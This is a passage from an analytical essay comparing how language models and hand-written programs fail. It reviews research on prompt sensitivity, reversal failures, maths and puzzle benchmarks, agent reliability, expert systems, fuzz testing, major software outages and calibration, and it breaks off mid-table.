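These results fit the definition of brittleness closely, but part of the effect came from the scoring. Standard scoring often compares the probabilities the model gives to the option labels, or searches the output for a fixed pattern, so it can mark a correct answer wrong if its form is unexpected. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates and had another language model judge whether each answer meant the right thing. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under standard scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across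 templates. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when the other model judged the answers.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. That seems right for average accuracy, but individual answers seem less stable. In the paper's own check, human markers judged answers to 300 questions, each asked in all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, and 48% of the hardest science questions, the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling can't explain the changes, though marking errors may explain a few. Average accuracy hardly changed because the gains and losses cancelled out.

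An answer in the wrong form is also a failure if another program has to read it, but a fairly visible one, because the program can report that it couldn't read the answer. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) collected 140,000 answers from four models under different instructions about output format, and found that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could parse the answers. Some large effects also remain. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the separator between the examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points.

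In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reworded each task five ways and tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The latest models were generally a little less sensitive to wording than older ones, but many still lost accuracy when only the wording changed.

### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether language models trained on who composed a piece of music can also identify the piece from the composer, as a database can. They invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" and trained GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each, always with the description before the name. The model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. On a second set of facts, with the names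 first, it was right 50% of the time in the trained order and 0% in reverse. For this second set, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name, so training had no measurable effect in the reverse direction.

GPT-4 was also tested on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked for the famous child of each parent it had correctly named, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son. This comparison is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order appeared in the training data.

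The models did not fail this way when the prompt contained the fact. Given "A is B", GPT-4 could infer that B is A, so the failure was in recalling what it had learned rather than in understanding the relation.

Newer models still find reversed questions harder than direct ones, but they often get them right. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and counted a fact as recalled only if the model could answer questions about it in both directions. When they had to answer immediately, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed to recall 25–33% of the facts. The facts differ from those in the GPT-4 test, so the results aren't strictly comparable. On multiple-choice questions, the models did as well with reversed questions as with direct ones. When they could write out their thoughts before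 answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, with the largest gains on rare facts and reversed questions.

The order of words in the training text seems to cause reversal failures. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in both directions. However, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) suggests that models trained this way still store each direction separately.

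### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of school maths problems, and models may have met some of them in training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In other versions they added two clauses that made the problem harder, or one that looked relevant but changed nothing. They tested 25 models, of which these are five:

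| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning. Changing the names and numbers in a problem is the cleanest test of this, but the evidence from that test is weak. With only 100 original problems, a score of 95% has a standard error of about two points, so GPT-4o's change is negligible and o1-preview's could be due to chance.

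Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated this part of the experiment on 20 of the openly available models, using a statistical method that accounts for some problems being harder than others. Only eight models' scores changed significantly. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder, and after adjusting for this, about half of those changes were no longer significant. A non-significant result from 100 templates doesn't prove that the other models were unaffected, and most of the 25 did score lower on the new versions. The most likely interpretation is that the effect is modest in small models and little or none in the best models of 2024.

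The irrelevant clause reduced accuracy far more, but Długosz and colleagues did not retest it. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Most models still had difficulty when given eight worked examples of the same problem without the irrelevant clause.

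This looks like a shortcut, since in nearly all school problems every number has a purpose, and a model that uses every number will usually be right. Pupils learn the same habit. Some of the test problems are also less clear than the one about kiwis. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably think the donation should count. But such problems can't account for the whole drop in accuracy.

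Adding the irrelevant clause lowered the score of o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, by about 15 points, compared with 32 for GPT-4o. Both models are from 2024, so these drops are a poor guide to how much 2026 models' scores would fall.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulated this with 15 models and six kinds of task. It compared complete instructions given in one message with incomplete requests that the user filled in over later messages. Performance was 39% lower on average in the conversations. The models lost some ability, but most of the drop came from much greater variation between attempts. Once a model had made a mistake, it usually failed to recover, even though the user kept supplying correct information.

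In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept that the drop is real but attribute it to models misjudging what the user intends. Their method for correcting this recovered much of the loss across several models, which suggests the models still had the ability. Under either explanation, the user still gets a wrong answer. There is too little evidence to tell how far the strongest models of 2026 still have this problem.

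### Puzzles of growing size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, directly tested whether models fail gradually or suddenly. It used puzzles that could be enlarged one step at a time, for example by adding disks to a stack that the player must move from one peg to another. It compared reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to zero.

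A fall to zero sounds like the opposite of graceful degradation, but the scoring can produce one without any sudden loss of ability. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and one wrong move spoils the solution. Suppose a model gets every move right 99.9% of the time, however large the puzzle:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
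| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This imaginary model is exactly as good at 12 disks as at seven, yet a graph of its scores would show a collapse.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Claude Opus mostly wrote, according to its acknowledgements, raised three further objections. First, models can write only a limited amount of text in one answer, and the large puzzles needed very long answers. At ten tokens per move, 13 disks would take more than 80,000 tokens. Second, some of the other puzzles had no solution, so a model could only fail them. Third, the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, since the disk puzzle needs many moves but a simple rule generates all of them. The paper recommended accepting solutions in other forms, which would separate knowing the method from carrying it out.

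These objections undermine the claim that reasoning itself breaks down at a certain puzzle size. They do not show that the models would otherwise have solved the puzzles, and a user who needs all 4,095 moves written out correctly still doesn't get them. How sudden the failure looks depends on whether one scores each move or the whole solution.

The same difficulty affects later work. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested seven reasoning models on logic puzzles of growing size. One model often ran past the output limit even on moderate sizes, and those answers counted as wrong. A model that tends to answer "yes, this has a solution" can score well without finding one, so each "yes" had to include a solution that a program could check.

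### More rules and longer documents

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reports similar tests on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In one experiment, the models had to write a text that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as word limits, forbidden words and a fixed opening. With 80 rules, none of the 160 responses from any model obeyed them all, whatever the layout of the prompt.

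This too may result from all-or-nothing scoring. A model that obeyed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all ten rules 60% of the time and all 80 rules less than 2% of the time. Compounding may not fully explain this, though. Eliav cites a 2025 study of up to 500 rules in which the strongest models held steady and then declined faster past a threshold.

The second experiment is better evidence of a sudden failure, because it scored questions individually. Eliav generated a book about 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, gave the models between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of it, and asked about single facts. Accuracy stayed close to perfect until some point between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, then dropped sharply. Layout suddenly mattered near that point, and for one model at 128,000 tokens, accuracy differed by 48 points between the best and worst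 layouts of the same facts. The best layout for one model could be the worst for another, as in the experiments of Sclar and colleagues.

Near the limit, the models mostly stopped answering. Refusals rose from none to between 79% and 90%, and in 5,760 questions about facts that the book did not contain, no model made up an answer. This failure is abrupt but unusually easy to see, and it is closer to fail-stop behaviour than most network failures are. Questions about invented creatures may encourage refusal because a model has no plausible guess to fall back on, and it might guess more often about an ordinary company report.

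### A hundred steps

An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or changing a booking. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time and nothing corrects an error, the agent completes the whole task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). People often use this calculation to argue that agents can't handle long tasks.

The weak assumption is that nothing corrects an error. If the agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do harm, the chance of success over *n* steps becomes (1 − 0.01(1 − *r*))ⁿ:

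| Share of errors repaired | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors can take ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Better checking can therefore take an agent from failing most long tasks to completing them reliably, even if its accuracy on each step stays the same. But if an early mistake makes later ones more likely, as in the conversations that Laban and Hayashi simulated, the true figures are worse than those in the first row.

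An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it, and agents seem to do this much better when they receive an explicit signal. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random, with a probability of 20%, by returning time-outs or error messages. Most models handled these failures almost perfectly, by trying again or finding another way. The same models handled a harmless rewording of the task less well. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but it may be because a failed tool returns an error message, while an agent that misreads an instruction gets no such signal.

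### Whether the same attempt fails twice

Rabanser and colleagues also ran every task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks, one on general research using web pages and files and the other on handling airline customers' requests. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of the runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. All the models had low consistency. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Overall reliability, which combines consistency with robustness and well-judged confidence, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more.

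Part of that contrast comes from the formula. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it in four runs out of five is far more useful, but its consistency falls from 1 to 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues chose such measures to separate reliability from ability. Their airline benchmark also has only 26 tasks, because they left out 24 that contained mistakes. Still, somebody who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know whether it will succeed tomorrow on a task it managed today, which they can't learn from its accuracy on a single run.

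*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines how a model's errors vary between attempts. It splits the error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes, and calls the share due to variance "error-incoherence". Suppose an agent has to repair a piece of software, and one test passes in a share *p* of the attempts. The average squared error on that test is 1 − *p*, of which (1 − *p*)² is bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance, so the error-incoherence is *p*. A test that always fails has an error-incoherence of zero, while one that fails once in ten attempts has 0.9, so a high value doesn't mean that a model fails often.

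Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repair and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in attempts with more actions than the median than in shorter ones, although their scores were similar. The failures in long attempts were thus spread over tests that sometimes passed, rather than concentrated on tests that always failed.

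Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. These models are from 2025, and the newest models may behave differently.

Incoherent errors make a system hard to predict, because a successful trial run guarantees little, but they are easier to repair than consistent ones. When the experimenters averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. The bias stayed the same, because a consistent error recurs in every attempt. Averaging doesn't work for many of the actions agents take, such as sending an email, because they can't be undone.

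### Gaps like the ones Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted

The same technology now does work that very few people can do. In November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to the two big open problems in optimisation, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. One solution is an efficient method for linear programming whose number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The other disproves a conjecture about how many edges one must follow to get between two corners of a high-dimensional shape. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the disproof. AI systems can evidently carry out long chains of reasoning, and mathematics suits such reasoning because a checker can reject any wrong step.

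This unevenness recalls Fodor and Pylyshyn's prediction that a network would draw one inference and miss another of the same form. Logic puzzles test this prediction most directly, and current models do well on them. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) tested GPT-5 on all 256 forms of the classic syllogism, an argument with two premises such as "all A are B". GPT-5 judged 255 correctly when the terms were ordinary words and all 256 when they were long random strings. A system that had learned each inference separately would be very unlikely to judge the random strings correctly. GPT-5's explanations were less reliable, and about a tenth of its correct judgments on random strings came with a wrong explanation.

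The reversal failure is the closest match to the prediction. A model could state a fact in one direction and fail completely in the other. If it stores the two directions separately, its representation is nearly the set of separate nodes that Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked. But the failure applies to facts the model has to recall. When the same fact is in the prompt, the model can easily reverse it, which a system without structured representations should not be able to do.

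They also expected the gaps to be arbitrary, but the known ones follow a pattern. Models do worse on rare facts and on facts asked for in an order they rarely saw in training, and they use irrelevant numbers of a kind that would matter in most school problems. People have similar gaps, and most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards. So the failures resemble the predicted ones more than they support the argument behind the prediction. This distinction may not matter much to users, since hardly any of them have seen the training data that would let them foresee many of these gaps.

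## How hand-written programs fail

The claim that neural networks degrade gracefully is partly a comparison with hand-written programs. Connectionists assumed that these programs break as soon as something unexpected happens, and their critics mostly replied that better programs were possible. For evidence about actual programs, both sides relied largely on a few anecdotes about expert systems. Measurements of ordinary software are more mixed.

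### Expert systems outside their field

MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. Doctors answered its questions about symptoms and test results, and it applied hand-written rules to recommend antibiotics. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that MYCIN, when used as intended, scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists.

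McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called such programs brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers planned and usually don't detect when they have reached their limits. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before that from the diarrhoea, which MYCIN left untreated. The failure was silent because the program didn't crash or refuse to answer, although McCarthy expected that a physician would know that this treatment was inadequate.

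MYCIN could also fail openly. When a user entered a bacterium discovered after the program was finished, it returned "unrecognized response". McCarthy called this stubborn, but it is close to fail-stop behaviour. The difference from the cholera case seems to be that MYCIN's vocabulary included cholera but not the new bacterium, so the program could detect an unknown word but could not detect when its rules failed to cover a situation described in familiar words.

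Douglas Lenat, who spent most of his career trying to solve this problem, gave other examples. In the lecture *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, he said that if someone asked MYCIN for help with a broken bicycle, it would name the kind of meningitis the bicycle most likely had. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a skin-disease program diagnosing measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. Lenat's slides for *The Promise and Limitations of AI* (2019) show such a program concluding with 92.71% confidence that its patient has measles.

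These illustrations show why an expert system could give an absurd answer, but they aren't test results, so they don't show how often real systems did. The program has a fixed list of possible answers and picks the best one, whatever the input. The Jets and Sharks network has the same defect when someone asks it about a third gang, and so does an image classifier that must choose among 1,000 categories. In these cases the absurdity comes from the fixed list, and it matters little whether people wrote the rules or a network learned them.

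Lenat and Feigenbaum describe expert systems as working on a high plateau of competence and then falling off its edge "precipitously". They say that people fall too, but from a wider plateau and more gently, because they have more general knowledge beneath their expertise. An engineer who doesn't recognize a circuit can still use general electronics, or try turning it off and on again. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore wanted to give programs more knowledge rather than turn to networks. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) announced a project to write down common sense by hand. By 2019 the project had taken 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat reported that when his company adapted the system to select patients for clinical trials, it already had 99.5% of the knowledge it needed. That figure measures how much knowledge could be reused, not how the system behaves on cases its builders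 did not foresee.

### Feeding programs random characters

The first systematic measurements came from a thunderstorm. A researcher was logged in to his workstation over a telephone line, and the storm added stray characters to what he typed. He expected the noise but not the crashes it caused in standard programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, then sent streams of random characters to 88 programs, including editors, compilers and mail readers. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or hung, meaning that it stopped responding. This method is now called fuzz testing, and researchers have repeated the experiment several times:

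| Year | Systems | Programs that crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Six versions of Unix | 25–33% |
| 1995 | Nine versions of Unix, including Linux | over 40% on the worst, 9% on Linux |
| 2006 | MacOS | 7% |
| 2020 | Linux | 12% |
| 2020 | MacOS | 16% |
| 2020 | FreeBSD | 19% |

The 1995 worst case comes from *Fuzz Revisited*, which also found no crashes in the network services it tested. The 2020 results, and the earlier figures for Linux and MacOS, come from *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021), which concludes that reliability has not improved. But its tests used inputs of up to about 100 million characters, instead of 100,000, and three of the nine Linux failures needed more input than any earlier test had supplied. Without those three, the Linux failure rate is 8%, about the same as in 1995.

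Some of the failures fit the definition of brittleness. Bison, a tool for building compilers, hung when its entire input was a single carriage return. Another program crashed if the first character was a vertical tab. A third contained a check for the error that crashed it, but the check had been defined to do nothing on the system where the crash occurred.

Still, on each of the three systems in the 2020 test, more than four fifths of the programs neither crashed nor hung on any of this random input, which is better than software's reputation would suggest. (The set of failing programs differed between systems, and 24 programs failed on at least one.) It is less clear what the other programs did instead. For most random input, the only sensible output is an error message, but the original experimenters note that they did not check whether the output was correct, so their failure rates leave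 out silent failures.

An image classifier would get a perfect score on such a test, because it never crashes on a grid of random pixels but returns a label. Under strong noise, for example, ResNet-152 labelled almost every image a bottle. A crash rate of zero is therefore no evidence of graceful degradation. When a program crashes on nonsense, its user at least learns that something is wrong.

### Changing the program itself

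Altering a program's code at random is the closest equivalent to lesioning a network. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, did this to 22 programs totalling more than 150,000 lines of code. Each change copied, deleted or swapped one randomly chosen statement or machine instruction. They altered only code that the program's tests ran, and then ran the tests again.

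On average, 36.8% of the altered versions of a program still passed every test, and the figure was at least 21.2% for every program. This contradicts the common belief, expressed by Lanier, that software breaks before it bends. Many changes are harmless partly because the same task can be done in many ways. For example, a standard sorting method splits a list into two parts and sorts each, and the result is the same whichever part it sorts first. Other changes only repeat a calculation or alter a value that the program never uses again.

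Programs also lose information as they run, and errors can disappear with it. If a program checks whether a temperature is above 100 degrees, an error that turns 150 into 180 has no effect. Langdon, Petke and Clark argue in *Dissipative Polynomials* that rounding has a similar effect in computer arithmetic. A disturbance deep inside a long calculation usually vanishes before it reaches the output, while one close to the output is easier to see. Piuri's networks absorbed faulty connections in much the same way.

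Hardware faults show the same effect. Shape of Code's *percolation of the impact of coding mistakes through a program* (2023) cites an experiment by Cho in which more than 80% of the bit flips of the kind that radiation causes had no detectable effect on the program's behaviour. That figure doesn't divide the remaining fifth into crashes and wrong results, and the division matters more than the total. Schulte's experiment allows a rough estimate for one small program, a simple sorting method called bubble sort. The researchers ran its altered versions once with proper tests and once with a test that required only that the program compile and run without crashing. Subtracting one result from the other gives:

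| Effect of one random change to bubble sort | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| Passes all the tests | about 27% |
| Runs without crashing, but fails a test | about 58% |
| Doesn't compile, or crashes | about 15% |

So a random change was almost four times as likely to produce a wrong result as to crash the program or stop it from compiling. A user would notice some of these wrong results at once, such as when the program printed nothing, but the program itself gave no sign of an error. One sorting program is weak evidence about software in general, but it shows that the usual assumption that damaged code simply stops can be badly wrong.

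In *Software is Not Fragile*, Langdon and Petke (2017) tried every simple change to the code that several programs executed. They report that up to 89% of the altered versions that compiled ran without error, and that a few were improvements. The 89% is a maximum, not an average, and it excludes changes that the compiler rejected. Rejection is useful because it makes the failure obvious, and trained networks have no equivalent.

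### Is a program that passes its tests correct?

All these survival rates depend on how good the tests are, since a weak test makes a program look robust. Schulte and colleagues found a survival rate of 26.7% for four sorting programs whose tests covered every instruction, 29.8% for programs with thousands of carefully built tests, and 43.7% for ordinary software, whose tests covered less than two fifths of the code on average. They also examined 35 altered versions of bubble sort by hand, and all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve differed from the original only in the spaces they printed.

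This is good evidence that about a quarter of random changes to small programs are harmless. The higher figure for ordinary software is less trustworthy because it depends partly on the tests used. For one program that compresses audio, 22% of machine-level changes passed one set of tests and 72% passed another.

In another experiment, Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and wrote a hidden test for each bug. They then generated 5,000 altered versions of each program that passed all the existing tests. For eight of the programs, at least one version also passed a hidden test, so a random change had repaired a planted bug. Schulte and colleagues present this as a way to fix bugs before anyone finds them, but it also means that programs could pass the original tests with or without the bug. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss differences between networks too. D'Amour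 and colleagues found that models with identical scores failed in different ways.

Networks do seem to have an advantage when changes accumulate. If each random change independently has a 37% chance of leaving a program working, the chance that it still works after five changes is less than 1%. NETtalk tolerated moderate changes to all its weights at once. The comparison is loose, since a small adjustment to a weight is milder than deleting a statement, and the changes to a program are not strictly independent. But language models can lose a whole layer and keep most of their accuracy, and this has no obvious counterpart among ordinary programs.

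Choosing the changes makes a great difference even in hand-written programs. Schulte's group altered a short sorting program 250 times in a row, keeping a change only if the tests still passed, and the program still sorted correctly at the end. Choosing helped here by avoiding the many harmful changes, whereas in networks it mostly served to find the rare harmful one.

### Ignoring errors on purpose

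Programmers can also make a program carry on after an error. A C program can write past the end of the block of memory set aside for some data. This may overwrite other data, crash the program or let an attacker take control of it. A safer compiler can add a check that halts the program when this happens. In *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (2004), Rinard, Cadar and colleagues instead used a compiler that discarded any write outside the block, made up a value for any read outside it, and let the program continue.

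They tested this on five widely used programs with known memory errors, including the Apache web server and several mail programs. The new versions survived inputs that crashed the originals or exposed them to attack, and then served later users correctly. In the mail program Mutt, for example, an over-long folder name overflowed its block of memory. The new version discarded the excess and requested a folder with the shortened name from the mail server. The server reported that no such folder existed, and Mutt handled that reply as it would for any mistyped name. The mail server Sendmail had a memory error even in everyday operation, so a version that halted at every such error was unusable.

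The approach suits servers because one request usually has little to do with the next, so an error doesn't spread far. It would be a poor choice for a program that calculates drug doses, where a made-up number could end up in the answer. Schulte and colleagues describe it as trading correctness for robustness. The connectionists had presented error tolerance as an automatic property of networks. Rinard's experiment shows that a compiler can add a version of it to existing C programs, but that doing so removes the signal that something went wrong.

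### A missing field and a list that grew too long

Two recent outages show what happens when small errors in code meet very large systems. Both companies published detailed reports.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs inside the core of Windows, where a crash brings down the whole computer. The software reads frequently updated files of rules that describe suspicious behaviour. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of rule was defined with 21 input fields, but the code that used these rules supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule accepted any value in the last field, so the program never read it. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a rule that did examine the 21st field, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing value.

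Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers went down, less than 1% of all those running Windows, but enough to ground flights and disrupt hospitals. The affected machines stopped working entirely. The failure was obvious, and CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That did not help computers that could no longer start, and people had to repair many of them by hand. By 29 July about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online.

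Testing had missed the mismatch because the tests, like the earlier rules, accepted any value in the 21st field. The program that checked new rule files also missed it, because it was written on the assumption that the software would supply all 21 values. Ordinary tests miss shortcuts in neural networks for much the same reason.

Cloudflare carries the traffic of roughly a fifth of the world's websites. Its report, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the failure to a change in who could see certain tables in a database. A query that listed the inputs for a bot-detection model did not specify which database to search, so after the change it returned many duplicates. The list normally had about 60 entries, and the program that handles web traffic had room for 200. The longer list exceeded this limit. The programmers had written the code as if that error could not occur, so the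 program stopped, and visitors to many websites saw an error page.

The failures began at about 11:20, and an automatic test raised the alarm at 11:31. Finding the cause took much longer. The system rebuilt the list every five minutes, and at first the new list was good or bad depending on which part of the database answered, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers initially suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

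Cloudflare was also running an older version of the same program for some customers. The bad list caused a loud failure in the newer version but a silent one in the older, which kept running and wrongly gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Low scores indicate bots, so customers who blocked visitors with low scores would have turned away real people.

Famous outages don't show how often code fails, because nobody writes a report about the days when it works. These outages were also large largely because both companies sent a new file to a vast number of machines within minutes. A faulty set of network weights sent out the same way could do similar damage. CrowdStrike responded partly by releasing such files in stages. But one unexpected field, or a list with too many entries, was enough to stop everything, which is the disproportion between cause and effect that connectionists complained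 about.

### Flaws that wait for a search

Average-case and worst-case robustness differ for programs too. Many security flaws let an attacker exploit a program by giving it input that ordinary users may never enter. In 2020, a test as simple as feeding programs random characters exposed several bugs that had survived in use since 1994.

In 1995 the fuzz testers sent random messages to programs with windows and menus. The programs mostly rejected complete nonsense at the first check, but messages that followed the rules of the format reached deeper parts of the code and revealed more bugs. A silent flaw can be worse than a crash. Heartbleed, found in 2014 in software that encrypts much of the web's traffic, let an attacker send a message that misstated its own length and receive parts of the server's memory in reply, while the server kept running normally.

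AI has now made searching for flaws much easier. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws that October than in any earlier full year, and that the company attributes the volume to language models. These figures include only the flaws that people have found. Some may be in new code, but most were probably already there, as the ring trick was in KataGo before anyone trained a program to look for it.

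So for either kind of system, a good record in ordinary use is weak evidence about the worst case. Writing several versions of a program also gives only limited protection. Schulte and colleagues cite a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task and made some of the same mistakes. A majority vote among the programs would not always remove those errors. Goodfellow's twelve networks similarly failed together on altered digits.

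Classifiers and hand-written programs still differ in where their bad inputs lie. An ordinary image classifier has an error very close to nearly every photograph, while a typical bug appears only under a particular condition. One of the Unix programs could track up to 100 unclosed opening marks at once and overflowed when there were more. Documents that stayed within that limit could not trigger the bug, whatever else they contained. Attackers also seem to leave most known flaws unused. Clubic reports that the share they exploit has stayed near 1.4% despite the surge.

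### Repair and proof

Miller, Zhang and Heymann traced each failure in 2020 to its cause in the source code, often a single missing check, and in many cases found the year the bug was introduced. A programmer can then add the check and keep the input that caused the failure as a permanent test. Five of the programs that had failed in the earlier experiments failed again in 2020, but none for the same reason. Retraining KataGo worked less well, because slight variations on the same trick kept beating it.

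A local repair works only if someone makes the fix and users receive it. For example, macOS was still using an old version of one program long after its developers had corrected the bug. A change can also introduce a new error, and both large outages began with routine updates.

The programming language Rust prevents most of the memory errors that are common in C. When Miller's group tested 14 utilities rewritten in Rust, none crashed, but three hung, compared with one of the standard versions. At least two of the three were still running, but very slowly, and one would have needed about 155 hours to finish. The sample is small, but the result is plausible because preventing memory errors doesn't make a slow method faster. The Cloudflare program that stopped was also written in Rust, which kept it from corrupting its memory but didn't prevent it from halting.

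Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. In 1989 Miller, Fredriksen and So thought the technique was not yet easy to apply to large systems. It is still laborious, but *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) gives strong evidence that it works. Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random but valid programs, compiled them with different compilers and compared the results. Every compiler they tested crashed on some programs and silently produced wrong code for others, and they reported more than 325 new bugs. But about six years of processor time turned up no wrong code in the part of one compiler, CompCert, that its developers had proved correct. The errors they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover.

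A proof like this rules out worst-case failures of the specified kind, which no amount of testing can do. But it requires a specification. A compiler has one because the programming language defines what each program should do. Nobody has written down what makes a photograph a picture of a cat, which is why people train networks for that task. Expert systems had the same difficulty, and a proof that MYCIN followed its rules exactly would not have corrected its advice on cholera.

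## Whether a network signals that it is failing

A hand-written program can report an error wherever a programmer has added a check for one. Neural networks rarely contain such checks. Their closest equivalent is the confidence, a probability that most classifiers attach to each answer. If confidence were low whenever a network was wrong, users could discard the low-confidence answers, and brittleness would do much less harm.

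### Measuring calibration

A classifier computes a score *z*ᵢ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). Its answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated network gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be right.

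The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the answers into bins by confidence. It takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers. Suppose a network gives 100 answers that fall into two bins:

| Answers | Average confidence | Number right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 54 | 90% | 5 points |
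| 40 | 70% | 22 | 55% | 15 points |

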